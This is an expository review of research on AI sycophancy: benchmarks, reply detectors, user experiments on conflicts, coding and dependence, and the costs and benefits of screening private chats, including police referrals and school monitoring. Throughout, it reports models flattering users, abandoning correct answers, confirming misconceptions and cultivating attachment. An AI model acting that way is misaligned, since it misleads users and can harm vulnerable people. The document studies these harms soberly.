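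The three scores don't necessarily move together, so whether training made a model more sycophantic can depend on which test a developer uses. The later stages of training made Tülu 3, an open model, less likely to abandon correct answers (from 50.9% to 45.7%) but more likely to mirror opinions (from 84.8% to 93.5%). Its ELEPHANT score barely changed.

Scores also need a baseline. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average, about the same as the 50% expected from random answers. ELEPHANT improves on this test by presenting the same dispute from each side in turn. If a model clears both people, each gets the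 answer they want, regardless of who was at fault.

Agreement is also often the right response, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* labels each of the user's claims as valid, refuted, contested and so on, and counts agreement as a failure only when the claim called for correction. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised this failure rate by about 7 percentage points. A test without such a profile may therefore understate how often an assistant with memory fails in this way.

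The *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures smaller shifts than outright agreement. The researchers wrote prompts about 349 factual claims, with some users sounding sceptical and others convinced. Two LLM annotators estimated how much confidence in the claim each prompt and each reply expressed. For each claim, the researchers then fitted a line:

log-odds of the reply's confidence = α + β × log-odds of the user's confidence

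The score is the average β multiplied by 100, so a score of 20 means the reply's expressed confidence moves about a fifth as far as the user's. In August 2026, the flagship models' scores ranged from +1 for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 when users asked questions. Those scores rose to +19 and +70 when users instead assigned a task that took a doubtful claim for granted. An assistant that holds firm when a user asks about a claim can therefore still repeat it in a document the user asks it to write.

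### A scale for rating conversations

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, followed the methods psychologists use to develop personality questionnaires. They wrote 30 statements based on earlier research and dictionary definitions of sycophancy, then asked 291 people to read a chatbot conversation and rate the chatbot on each statement. After dropping statements that didn't group clearly with others, they tested a revised list of 16 on another 291 people. Eight statements remained, in three groups: uncritical agreement ("Supported A's viewpoint"), obsequiousness ("Appeared eager to please A") and excitement ("Appeared excited to engage with A").

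In a third sample of 295 people, the three-group model fit the ratings better than a one-group model, although one fit statistic narrowly missed its usual threshold. Readers gave much higher scores to chatbots instructed to flatter the user than to those instructed to challenge the user (d = 2.32 in the second study and 1.57 in the third). Three language models applied the scale to 838 conversations and separated the two kinds of chatbot even more sharply (d > 4).

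This is good evidence that the scale detects flattery and agreement. However, the chatbots were deliberately extreme, and ordinary assistants will be harder to tell apart. The total score also combines qualities that affect people differently. Readers trusted chatbots more when they seemed excited and less when they seemed obsequious, so two chatbots with the same total could make opposite impressions. In addition, two of the three agreement statements are reverse-scored, and a mistake in reversing them could produce inconsistent totals like those of Sehgal and colleagues, who used the same three sub-scores.

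The readers in these studies judged a chatbot's conduct toward somebody else. Nobody measured what the conversation did to the person who had it.

### Detecting sycophancy in a single reply

To flag sycophantic replies in its logs, a company has to recognize them one at a time. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how well software can do this. They asked 17 models whether various everyday choices, such as cleaning up after pets, were good or bad. They put each question to each model 30 times and, for each model, kept the topics on which at least 80% of its answers agreed. Then they started new conversations in which the user said they preferred the opposite view. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it switched to the user's side.

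This produced 290,460 labelled replies. The models switched sides between 5% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 56% (Mistral 7B) of the time, and more capable models generally did so less. The researchers then gave 14 detectors the replies without the users' messages. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.70. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of steady replies would catch only about 18% of the reversals. Two language models simply prompted to spot sycophancy did worse, averaging 0.54 and 0.59.

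Detectors also did worse on unfamiliar models. One scored 0.67 on replies from the model family it was trained on and 0.60 on replies from other families. Training on many models helped. A detector trained on nine open models reached 0.79 on OpenAI's models, although in a differently designed test. A company could improve detection by also giving the detector the user's message.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would identify reversals without showing whether they harmed the user. Jiang and colleagues chose topics with two defensible sides, so a user who gets an answer matching their own leaning may be no worse off.

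### Willingness to make up after a conflict

Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy's effects on people in three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points higher on being in the right (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behaviour (0.22 to 0.75).

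In the other two experiments, participants read a single reply about an invented conflict. The effects were larger, at 2.07 and 1.55 points for feeling in the right and 1.34 and 1.04 points for willingness to make amends. Making the reply sound warm or machine-like did not change these judgments, and neither did telling participants that a human had written it.

However, in the live experiment reported in their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed the non-sycophantic comparison assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference between the groups may therefore have come from people backing down when the assistant condemned them. The experiment had no neutral version, so there is no way to tell how much.

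Participants also reported only what they intended to do, minutes after the chat, and nobody checked who later apologized. In the live experiment, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The case for apologizing is clearer in the invented conflicts because online readers had judged the person to be at fault.

The "dependence" in the paper's title mostly refers to people's stated likelihood of using the model again for similar questions, which was 13% higher after a sycophantic chat. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. Anthropic's approval ratings couldn't show how the same users would have rated a franker answer. Random assignment avoids that problem, but only for comparing approval with condemnation.

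### Novices fixing code

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) measured performance instead of intentions. Twenty-four undergraduates each tried to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the highly sycophantic one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

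Students brought a similar number of misconceptions to both chatbots and relied on both to a similar degree. The sycophantic chatbot confirmed the misconceptions, so students spent more time following bad advice when they used it. Afterwards, 17 of the 24 students could not describe any difference related to sycophancy, and their ratings of how helpful, reliable and enjoyable the chatbots were did not differ significantly. Asking users whether an assistant had misled them would probably have missed this effect.

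However, the less sycophantic chatbot had more information than an ordinary assistant would, because another model used the answer key to identify the student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots. Some of the gap may therefore reflect unusually good tutoring. The number of correct beliefs students held did not differ significantly between the chatbots, but their confidence shifted toward the right answers only with the less sycophantic one.

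The researchers also had students write down their theories before asking for help. In pilot tests, people who asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code" got similar answers from both chatbots. So how much a sycophantic assistant misleads people depends partly on whether they reveal what they already think.

Jiang and colleagues cite another experiment, *Does sycophancy change decisions?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), as showing that sycophantic replies significantly shift the choices people make with an AI's help.

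### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment with a neutral comparison. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because uncritical support could do the most damage there.

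The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one, using results from the 1,364 people in the analysis:

| Outcome | Effect size (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Less satisfied with real-world social interactions | 0.20 | Yes |
| Smaller preference for people over the AI as a source of advice | 0.19 | Yes |
| Felt less understood by other people | 0.08 | No |
| Rated themselves further above the average person | 0.06 | No |
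| Spent less time with others | 0.03 | No |
| Change in intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |

The groups also did not differ in emotional well-being, which agrees with other trials of about this length.

Social satisfaction averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. If the scores follow bell curves, a random member of the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random member of the neutral group about 56% of the time. The researchers registered this measure in advance as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

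An average also doesn't show who changed. If everyone lost 0.19 points, few would notice. If one person in 20 lost 3.8 points and the rest lost nothing, the average would be the same, but some of those people would be seriously harmed. Screening logs could be useful only in the second case.

Ibrahim and colleagues found in a further experiment with 1,099 people that one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral version did. This is another reason to suspect that condemnation contributed to the large effects that Cheng and colleagues found. But the two teams asked participants different questions, and a person can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more.

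When 500 participants briefly tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% said they would continue with the sycophantic one rather than either milder one. Participants were more likely to say that the sycophantic version understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### Doses of friendliness

An assistant can also foster dependence by acting like a friend, even if it doesn't always agree with the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and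 answered questions again a month later.

At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment, however, grew. Sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it grew faster over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" becoming detached from "liking", as happens in addiction. It could also be ordinary fondness for something that is about to end. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

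Both appeal and attachment peaked at moderate levels of relationship-seeking, so toning down a very relationship-seeking assistant could make people more attached to it. The conversation topic affected reliance more than the assistant's manner did. Discussing emotional topics instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, while making the assistant relationship-seeking raised it by 2.7.

These trials provide evidence about mild effects on ordinary users, but little about severe ones. If serious harm affects 0.15% of users, the 1,364 people in the three-week trial would include about two cases. Researchers also try to prevent serious harm in the people they study. Cheng and colleagues asked about low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, and Kirk and colleagues monitored participants' welfare throughout.

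### When a score can replace an outcome

A surrogate measure is an easily measured quantity that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters. For example, doctors often judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure because waiting for strokes takes years. Surrogates can fail badly. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress these heartbeats. The drugs tested in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial did suppress them, but increased deaths.

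In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a valid surrogate. Applied to chatbots, it requires that changing the assistant changes both the sycophancy score and the user's outcome, and that the score predicts the outcome. It also requires that, for users with the same score, the outcome doesn't depend on which assistant they used:

P(outcome | score, assistant) = P(outcome | score)

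If this holds, the score accounts for the assistant's whole effect on users. Otherwise, two assistants with the same score can do different amounts of harm.

The experiments support the first requirement for some outcomes, since more sycophantic assistants changed what people intended, achieved or felt. The other requirements have much less evidence. The closest is a mediation analysis by Ibrahim and colleagues, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Their variable was the gap between how understood participants felt by the AI and by the people in their lives. It accounted for 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. The remaining effect, about 0.11 points, was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show it was zero.

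That variable was also a feeling participants reported, not a score for the replies. Feeling understood by the AI did not explain the drop by itself. How the AI compared with the user's friends and family mattered, and tests of an assistant's replies contain no information about those people.

Kirk and colleagues' results suggest two further difficulties. A surrogate can satisfy Prentice's criterion even if its relationship with the outcome is curved, but then a developer can't assume that a lower score is safer. And if one assistant attracts more emotional conversations than another, its users may become more reliant on it even if both assistants' replies score the same.

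Comparing two assistants can't show that a sycophancy score is a reliable substitute for measuring harm, because many other differences between the assistants could explain why one group of users fared worse. Researchers would need to randomize people among many assistants, then check whether differences in score predicted differences in outcome. Kirk and colleagues took a step toward this design by comparing five versions. The result would also have to hold for different kinds of users, since a score that predicts harm for the average person may not predict it for those at most risk.

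### How a lower score can mean more harm

Suppose an assistant has a million users, including 20,000 vulnerable people in long conversations, and each user needs a frank answer once. The old assistant gives a sycophantic answer 20% of the time. The new one does so 30% of the time for vulnerable users and 5% of the time for other users. Suppose also that a sycophantic answer seriously harms one in 50 vulnerable users who receive it, and one in 10,000 others.

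| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers to vulnerable users | 20% | 30% |
| Sycophantic answers to other users | 20% | 5% |
| Sycophantic answers overall | 20% | 5.5% |
| Vulnerable users harmed | 80 | 120 |
| Other users harmed | 20 | 5 |
| Total harmed | 100 | 125 |

The new assistant is sycophantic about a quarter as often but harms 25% more people. A test of short questions from untroubled users would give it a score near 5% and miss the problem.

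Assistants treat distressed users differently. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by asking them to judge the behaviour described in Reddit posts, first as a third party's and then as the user's own. The models withheld 28% to 46% of their criticisms when the user was the person at fault. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash about the user's recent emotional state increased this kind of sycophancy by 17 to 25 percentage points. The example uses the top of that range. Across the models, loneliness and distress had the largest effects. Some of this restraint may be kind, since a distressed person may not be ready for criticism, but the models often avoided giving any judgment.

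The example also assumes that a sycophantic answer is 200 times as likely to harm a vulnerable user as anyone else. If the ratio were below about 74, the new assistant would harm fewer people overall. For mild effects, it is uncertain whether vulnerable users face even a slightly higher risk. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects of sycophancy were concentrated among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI. A ratio of 74 is more plausible for psychosis or suicide, but no experiment has measured it.

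### What an evaluation centred on users would report

In an evaluation centred on users, researchers would first choose an outcome to measure in participants' lives. For advice about conflicts, they could ask participants two weeks later whether they had apologized, and ask the other person how the two were getting along. They should report how many participants got much worse as well as the average change, because a harm screen is meant to find those people.

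The report should also describe each person's exposure, including the number and length of their conversations and how sycophantic the replies were. Assigning someone to a sycophantic assistant doesn't guarantee much sycophancy, as the open questions in Bo and colleagues' pilot tests showed. Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chat history after every session, so their trial may understate the effects of an assistant that remembers its users.

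The meaning of the result depends on the comparison group. Sycophancy appears more influential when the sycophantic assistant is compared with a condemning one than with a neutral one. Models tend to affirm people by default, so Ibrahim and colleagues used a second model to remove affirming language from the neutral assistant's replies. Comparing with a group that doesn't use AI instead tests whether people would be better off without the assistant.

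Researchers should keep following participants after the conversations stop, because otherwise they can't distinguish a passing mood from lasting harm. People may recover from a bad decision within days, or realize only months later that leaving a job was a mistake.

The researchers should also say which groups they planned to examine and whether they had enough people in each. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, a study needs about 800 people in two equal groups. If vulnerable users make up 2% of the population, a random sample would need about 40,000 people to include 800 of them. Recruiting vulnerable people deliberately, with clinical support and rules for stopping early, is more practical, but it may be unethical to assign them to an assistant that researchers expect to harm them.

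### The case for testing replies

That ethical problem is a strong argument for output tests. Developers can test whether a model endorses a delusion by showing it an invented or donated conversation, without exposing anyone to the answer. They don't need to prove a reply would harm a particular person before deciding that their assistant shouldn't give it.

Output tests are also fast enough to keep up with new models. Botas and colleagues collected about 201,000 replies from 18 models, and they can add another as soon as its developer offers access. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. By the time researchers have recruited people for a trial, followed them and reported the results, most users may have switched to a different assistant.

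Speed matters most before a release. The people who tried OpenAI's April 2025 update in advance seemed to like it, and experiments suggest that users often prefer sycophantic replies and don't notice the harm. A test that compares replies with what the facts warrant might have given OpenAI an earlier warning, because it doesn't depend on whether users are pleased.

Developers can make these tests more informative by using long conversations, adding a user's history and describing some users as lonely or distressed. They should report the results separately for each group. In the example above, separate scores would have shown sycophancy toward vulnerable users rising from 20% to 30% before anyone used the new assistant.

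## What happens after a flag, and what false alarms cost

When screening flags a conversation, the developer has to decide what to do about one user, who is probably unharmed. If the developer instead finds a fault by testing the assistant's replies, it can fix the fault for every user at once.

### What a flag can trigger

OpenAI has described its responses in a series of posts since August 2025. The table runs from mild to severe and gives the main cost to a user whom the system flags by mistake:

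| Response | When OpenAI uses it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Changed reply | Signs of distress, delusion, dependence or danger | A guarded or less useful answer |
| Break reminder | Long sessions, with or without a flag | A brief interruption |
| Different model | Sensitive conversations | Loss of the model the user chose |
| Crisis-line message | Talk of suicide | Annoyance, and less attention to later messages |
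| Ended chat or paused account | Apparent fixation on violence | Loss of help, including with unrelated work |
| Human review | Possible violence or serious self-harm | A stranger reads private messages |
| Notice to a parent or chosen contact | Acute distress in a teenager, or serious self-harm risk in an adult who opted in | Exposure of a private matter |
| Police referral | Imminent and credible threat to others | A police visit or detention |

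OpenAI mostly describes mild responses to delusions and emotional dependence, the harms closest to sycophancy. In a sample answer to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, ChatGPT acknowledges the fear, states that no aircraft can do this, offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a friend or a professional. That seems right for a frightened person. A novelist who wanted the next line of dialogue would find it useless, but could explain and try again.

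The safety summaries that carry context between chats could make such a mistake last longer. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. In its tests of risks that emerged across several conversations, safe-response performance improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality, which could reflect many small errors or a few summaries that badly misdescribe someone. A person misdescribed this way might get wary answers to harmless questions without knowing why. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries, but people with badly wrong summaries were probably too few to affect that comparison.

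Constantin reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) that, under newer measures, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. OpenAI is also withholding practical weapons information from all teenagers, even when a question appears harmless, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Software must guess who is a teenager to apply that rule, though it doesn't have to judge the teenager's intentions. Constantin notes that adults misclassified as teenagers can confirm their age through an outside company, so for them a false alarm means an identity check.

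The staff who review possible threats of violence read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that they can dismiss a flag, and that users can appeal a ban. Review stops many false alarms from going further, but it also lets a reviewer read the messages of people who did nothing wrong.

### Telling someone else

Involving a third party is more intrusive for the user, though less so if the user chose that person in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative. If software detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide, ideally within an hour, whether to send the contact a short notice without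 any of the transcript. OpenAI concedes that a notice may not always reflect what the person is experiencing. ChatGPT warns the user before the review, so even a flag that reviewers reject may make the user more careful about what they tell ChatGPT.

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that few people were likely to come across the crisis feature. When a producer asked ChatGPT about it, ChatGPT at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her organization's peer-support groups had wanted a way to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, thought people who had never told anyone about suicidal thoughts might be more reluctant to sign up, because those seriously considering suicide often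 believe they are a burden.

Parents with linked accounts can also receive notices. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, reports that no alerts arrived when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Waiting for a pattern is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but it misses a teenager who reveals a plan in their first chat. ChatGPT also missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the institute thought it should have given. Test accounts can reveal missed cases like these, but measuring how often parents get needless alerts would require data from real families.

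### Calling the police

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A case in Canada led to pressure to refer more threats against other people. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that in June 2025 the company's software had flagged an account belonging to the person who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI banned the account after human review but didn't tell the police because it found no credible and imminent planning. It no longer requires a user to mention a target, method and time before it refers a case, and O'Leary wrote that it would now refer the same account. The province sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge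 shooting*).

Looser criteria will catch more people who are planning violence, but also more who aren't. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, found that OpenAI's announcement of the referrals gave no figures for arrests or charges, so outsiders can't estimate how many were false alarms. OpenAI said that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One concerned a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Investigators need an assistant's replies to judge whether it encouraged a user.

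### What happened in schools

US schools have been acting on flags for longer. Companies such as Gaggle scan students' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying and alert school officials. Fortune (2025) carried an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework.

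A PPV of about a third is far better than a chatbot company could expect for a rare harm. But the alerts covered many kinds of trouble, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of these students were suicidal. Gaggle also uses trained reviewers to decide which flagged material merits an alert, according to Education Week (2021), so the nonissues in Lawrence probably got through both software and human review. Nobody knows how many students in trouble Gaggle missed. Companies closely guard their false-alarm rates, so outsiders can learn them only where schools keep their own records.

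In one Washington state school district, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of those enrolled, were the subject of an alert within a year, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press reprinted by Value The Markets. At the district's arts school, about one student in four triggered an alert, including one who had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. Arts students may write more material that misleads a classifier, as thriller writers do with chatbots.

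A false alarm can still do some good. A counselor in the same district said that alerts let her meet students she might not have met before. For other students the experience was unpleasant or worse:

- Security guards in Lawrence took a student out of class for questioning after she uploaded a photography portfolio. The AI Incident Database carries her account, in which she concludes that the offending picture showed two girls in tank tops.
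- Gaggle reported a 13-year-old who had written about a past suicide attempt and subsequent therapy for a school assignment. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project quotes him as saying that he had been "trying to be vulnerable with this teacher".
- Some children undergo involuntary psychiatric examinations. A civil rights attorney told the Associated Press that a very high number of them remember the examination as traumatic, not as help.

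The boy's case shows a harm that a count of false alarms doesn't include. He had told an adult something important, in answer to a question, and the reaction gave him a reason not to do it again. Classmates who heard about it had the same reason, although the software never flagged them.

Stored alerts also create a privacy risk for students whose alerts were justified. Newsday reports that journalists who made a records request accidentally gained access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents, which had no password protection. The consequences of an alert may also depend on who the student is. The American Academy of Pediatrics warns of bias in how schools handle alerts about students of color and LGBTQ+ students, and in the algorithms.

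Gaggle's evidence of benefit is weak. A spokeswoman told Education Week that the company had saved 1,408 lives in a year, a number based on reports from school districts, flagged material that contained a "clear and definitive" suicide plan, or both. A student who writes down a plan is in danger, but most people who plan suicide don't die by it, and some of these students would have got help anyway. The number of lives saved is the difference between deaths with and without the alerts, and a count of flags doesn't measure that difference.

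Social media companies have published even less. Facebook began using AI to look for suicidal posts in 2017, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the past year. He didn't give a false-alarm rate or report what happened to those people. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans released Radar, an app that scanned the tweets of people its users followed, without those people's consent, and alerted users to worrying ones. Critics pointed out that a bully could use the app to learn when a victim was most vulnerable, and Samaritans suspended it within about ten days.

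### When a flag justifies a response

These costs and benefits determine how reliable a flag has to be. Suppose that a response does an amount of good B for a flagged person who is in trouble and an amount of harm C to one who isn't. If p is the probability that the person is in trouble, the company should act when the expected good exceeds the expected harm:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

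p > C / (C + B)

If helping a true case does 20 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the threshold for p is 1/21, or about 4.8%. For a yes-or-no flag, p is the PPV. The screen with 95% specificity from the earlier example has a PPV of 2.6%, which is below the threshold, so the company shouldn't use it for this response.

B measures how much good the response does, which can be small even when the harm is severe. If a crisis-line message helps one true case in a hundred, B is a hundredth of what it would be if the message always worked. B can also be negative. A police visit might convince someone with delusions about surveillance that they were right, in which case no flag would be accurate enough to justify the visit.

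Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, built this trade-off into a score for comparing tests, called net benefit. With n people and a threshold of t, it is:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last fraction equals C / B, so it converts false alarms into the same units as true cases. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, and a test with a net benefit of 0.001 is as useful as one that correctly flags one person in 1,000 and raises no false alarms.

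The next table applies the formula to the three screens from the earlier example, each of which catches 1,350 of the 1,500 harmed users in a million. The thresholds are illustrative. They assume that helping a true case is worth 99 times the cost of a false alarm for a gentler reply, 20 times for a notice to a chosen contact, and no more than the cost of a false alarm for a police referral. The numbers are net benefit per million users:

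| Specificity | Gentler reply (1%) | Notice to a contact (4.8%) | Police referral (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 846 | −1,146 | −48,575 |
| 99% | 1,249 | 851 | −8,635 |
| 99.9% | 1,340 | 1,300 | 351 |

With 99% specificity, a flag justifies a gentler reply and a notice to a contact, but sending the police would do far more harm than good. People will disagree about the right thresholds, so Vickers and Elkin recommend plotting net benefit over a range of them. A company could publish this curve and let readers apply their own values.

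The company could also give everyone the response. At the 1% threshold, this would have a net benefit of −8,586 per million, because 998,500 unharmed users would get guarded replies they didn't need. But among users whom the 95% screen doesn't flag, about one in 6,300 is harmed, so if B is more than about 6,300 times C, those users should get the response too. Replacing a flattering answer with an honest one may well meet this condition, since most unharmed users lose little by it and many gain.

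Net benefit counts only the effects on flagged people, but the school cases suggest that monitoring can affect everyone. In the top left cell of the table, the gain from gentler replies equals the harm from 83,725 false alarms, or about a twelfth of a false alarm for each of a million users. If users worry or hold back because they know software reads their chats, and this harms the average user by more than that amount, the screen does more harm than good. Nobody has measured this harm for chatbots.

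### Why accuracy is not enough

A correct flag can still lead to nothing useful. Student Privacy Compass argues that, without other support, correctly identifying a student at risk of self-harm will at best achieve nothing. RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) explains that schools turned to monitoring software because they were short of money and staff. The same shortages make it harder for schools to help the students the software flags.

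Doctors have dealt with this problem for decades. In 1968 Wilson and Jungner set out ten principles for disease screening in a report for the World Health Organization, and having a suitable test is only one of them. The condition should also be an important problem with a recognizable early stage, and doctors should understand how it develops. There should be an accepted treatment, facilities to provide it and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The public should find the test acceptable. The cost of finding and treating cases should be reasonable relative to other medical spending, and screening should be ongoing.

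Harm from sycophancy is plausibly important, but it fails several of the other criteria for screening. Researchers don't know how many people who become attached to a chatbot are later harmed by it, or how many lose interest after a month. No trial has established a treatment, and there is no agreement on who needs one. Less sycophantic replies are an obvious candidate treatment, but they might come too late for someone who already holds a delusion, and a user who dislikes them can switch to another assistant.

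The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises on preventive care, also asks whether screening improves people's health. In 2023 it recommended that primary care doctors screen all adults for depression, but found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening them for suicide risk. It reached the same conclusions for adolescents aged 12 to 18 in 2022. The Task Force had better evidence that finding and treating depression helps people, even though suicide is the graver outcome. In both kinds of screening, patients knowingly answer questions in a clinic that can offer care. A company that scans chats without users' knowledge for a less well-defined harm should need at least as much evidence.

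Schools could have collected some of the missing evidence about what happens after a flag. District Administration summarizes a report that advises them to track false positives and what staff do after an alert, including discipline and police involvement, and to work with researchers to study whether students benefit. K-12 Dive reports that there is still little evidence that AI surveillance is the best way to keep students safe. OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027 that will cover how well its safeguards work, but Rijo notes that it hasn't listed the metrics it will use.

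### What California requires companies to measure

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor signed that October, applies to "companion chatbots", meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and it must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report the number of these referrals each year, along with their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The reports can't include users' personal information, and the state will publish data from them.

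The law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but, as the Daily Journal points out, gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. An operator might use a validated questionnaire, a classifier that clinicians have checked, or something weaker. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that operators may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive mental-health information to comply.

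According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often suicidal ideation occurred and submit to regular third-party audits. The enacted law requires neither. It does require operators to report the number of referrals, which rises with false alarms as well as true cases. If the screens in the example above triggered the referrals, the one with 95% specificity would produce 51,275 and the one with 99% would produce 11,335, though both would reach the same 1,350 true cases. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that the company using the first screen had much more troubled users, or that it took better care of them.

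Anyone injured because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law sets no penalty for a needless referral, so a cautious operator will probably choose a low cut-off. A low cut-off is defensible for a message with a hotline number, but it would make the reported totals even harder to interpret. The reporting rules don't cover delusions, dependence or sycophancy.

### Whether to screen private chats at all

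Supporters of using existing detection tools can point out that companies already scan conversations to enforce their own rules. Looking for dependence in the same text would seem a small further intrusion. Adler complained that the warning signs in the Brooks case were detectable and the company didn't act on them, and British Columbia's lawsuit is based on a similar complaint about violence. A company that ignores a warning about a user who later dies will struggle to defend that decision.

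However, such cases draw attention to people a company failed to help, not to those a lower cut-off would wrongly flag. People who are wrongly flagged do sometimes object. Students in Lawrence sued their school district over Gaggle, and the Lawrence Journal-World quotes their claim that it conducts "drag-net searches" of all students without any suspicion of wrongdoing.

That objection would apply even if every alert were correct. The EFF, a digital rights group, opposes software that monitors students' private chats and searches, and argues that it often disproportionately targets disadvantaged, minority and LGBTQ youth. Sehgal and colleagues likewise don't think that being able to infer depression from chat histories would by itself justify silently screening them. The loss could be serious for people who use a chatbot because they can't afford therapy, since they may have nobody else to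 confide in. Schools are an imperfect precedent because students can't easily opt out and officials can punish them, whereas adults can change chatbots to avoid screening, but only if they know about it.

Limiting screens to aggregate statistics, roughly as Moore and colleagues recommend for their own codes, would avoid most of the problems caused by false alarms. Users would still lose some privacy, because software has to process the conversations and somebody has to read a sample to measure its errors. Aggregate statistics would also not help a user who is already in a delusional spiral.

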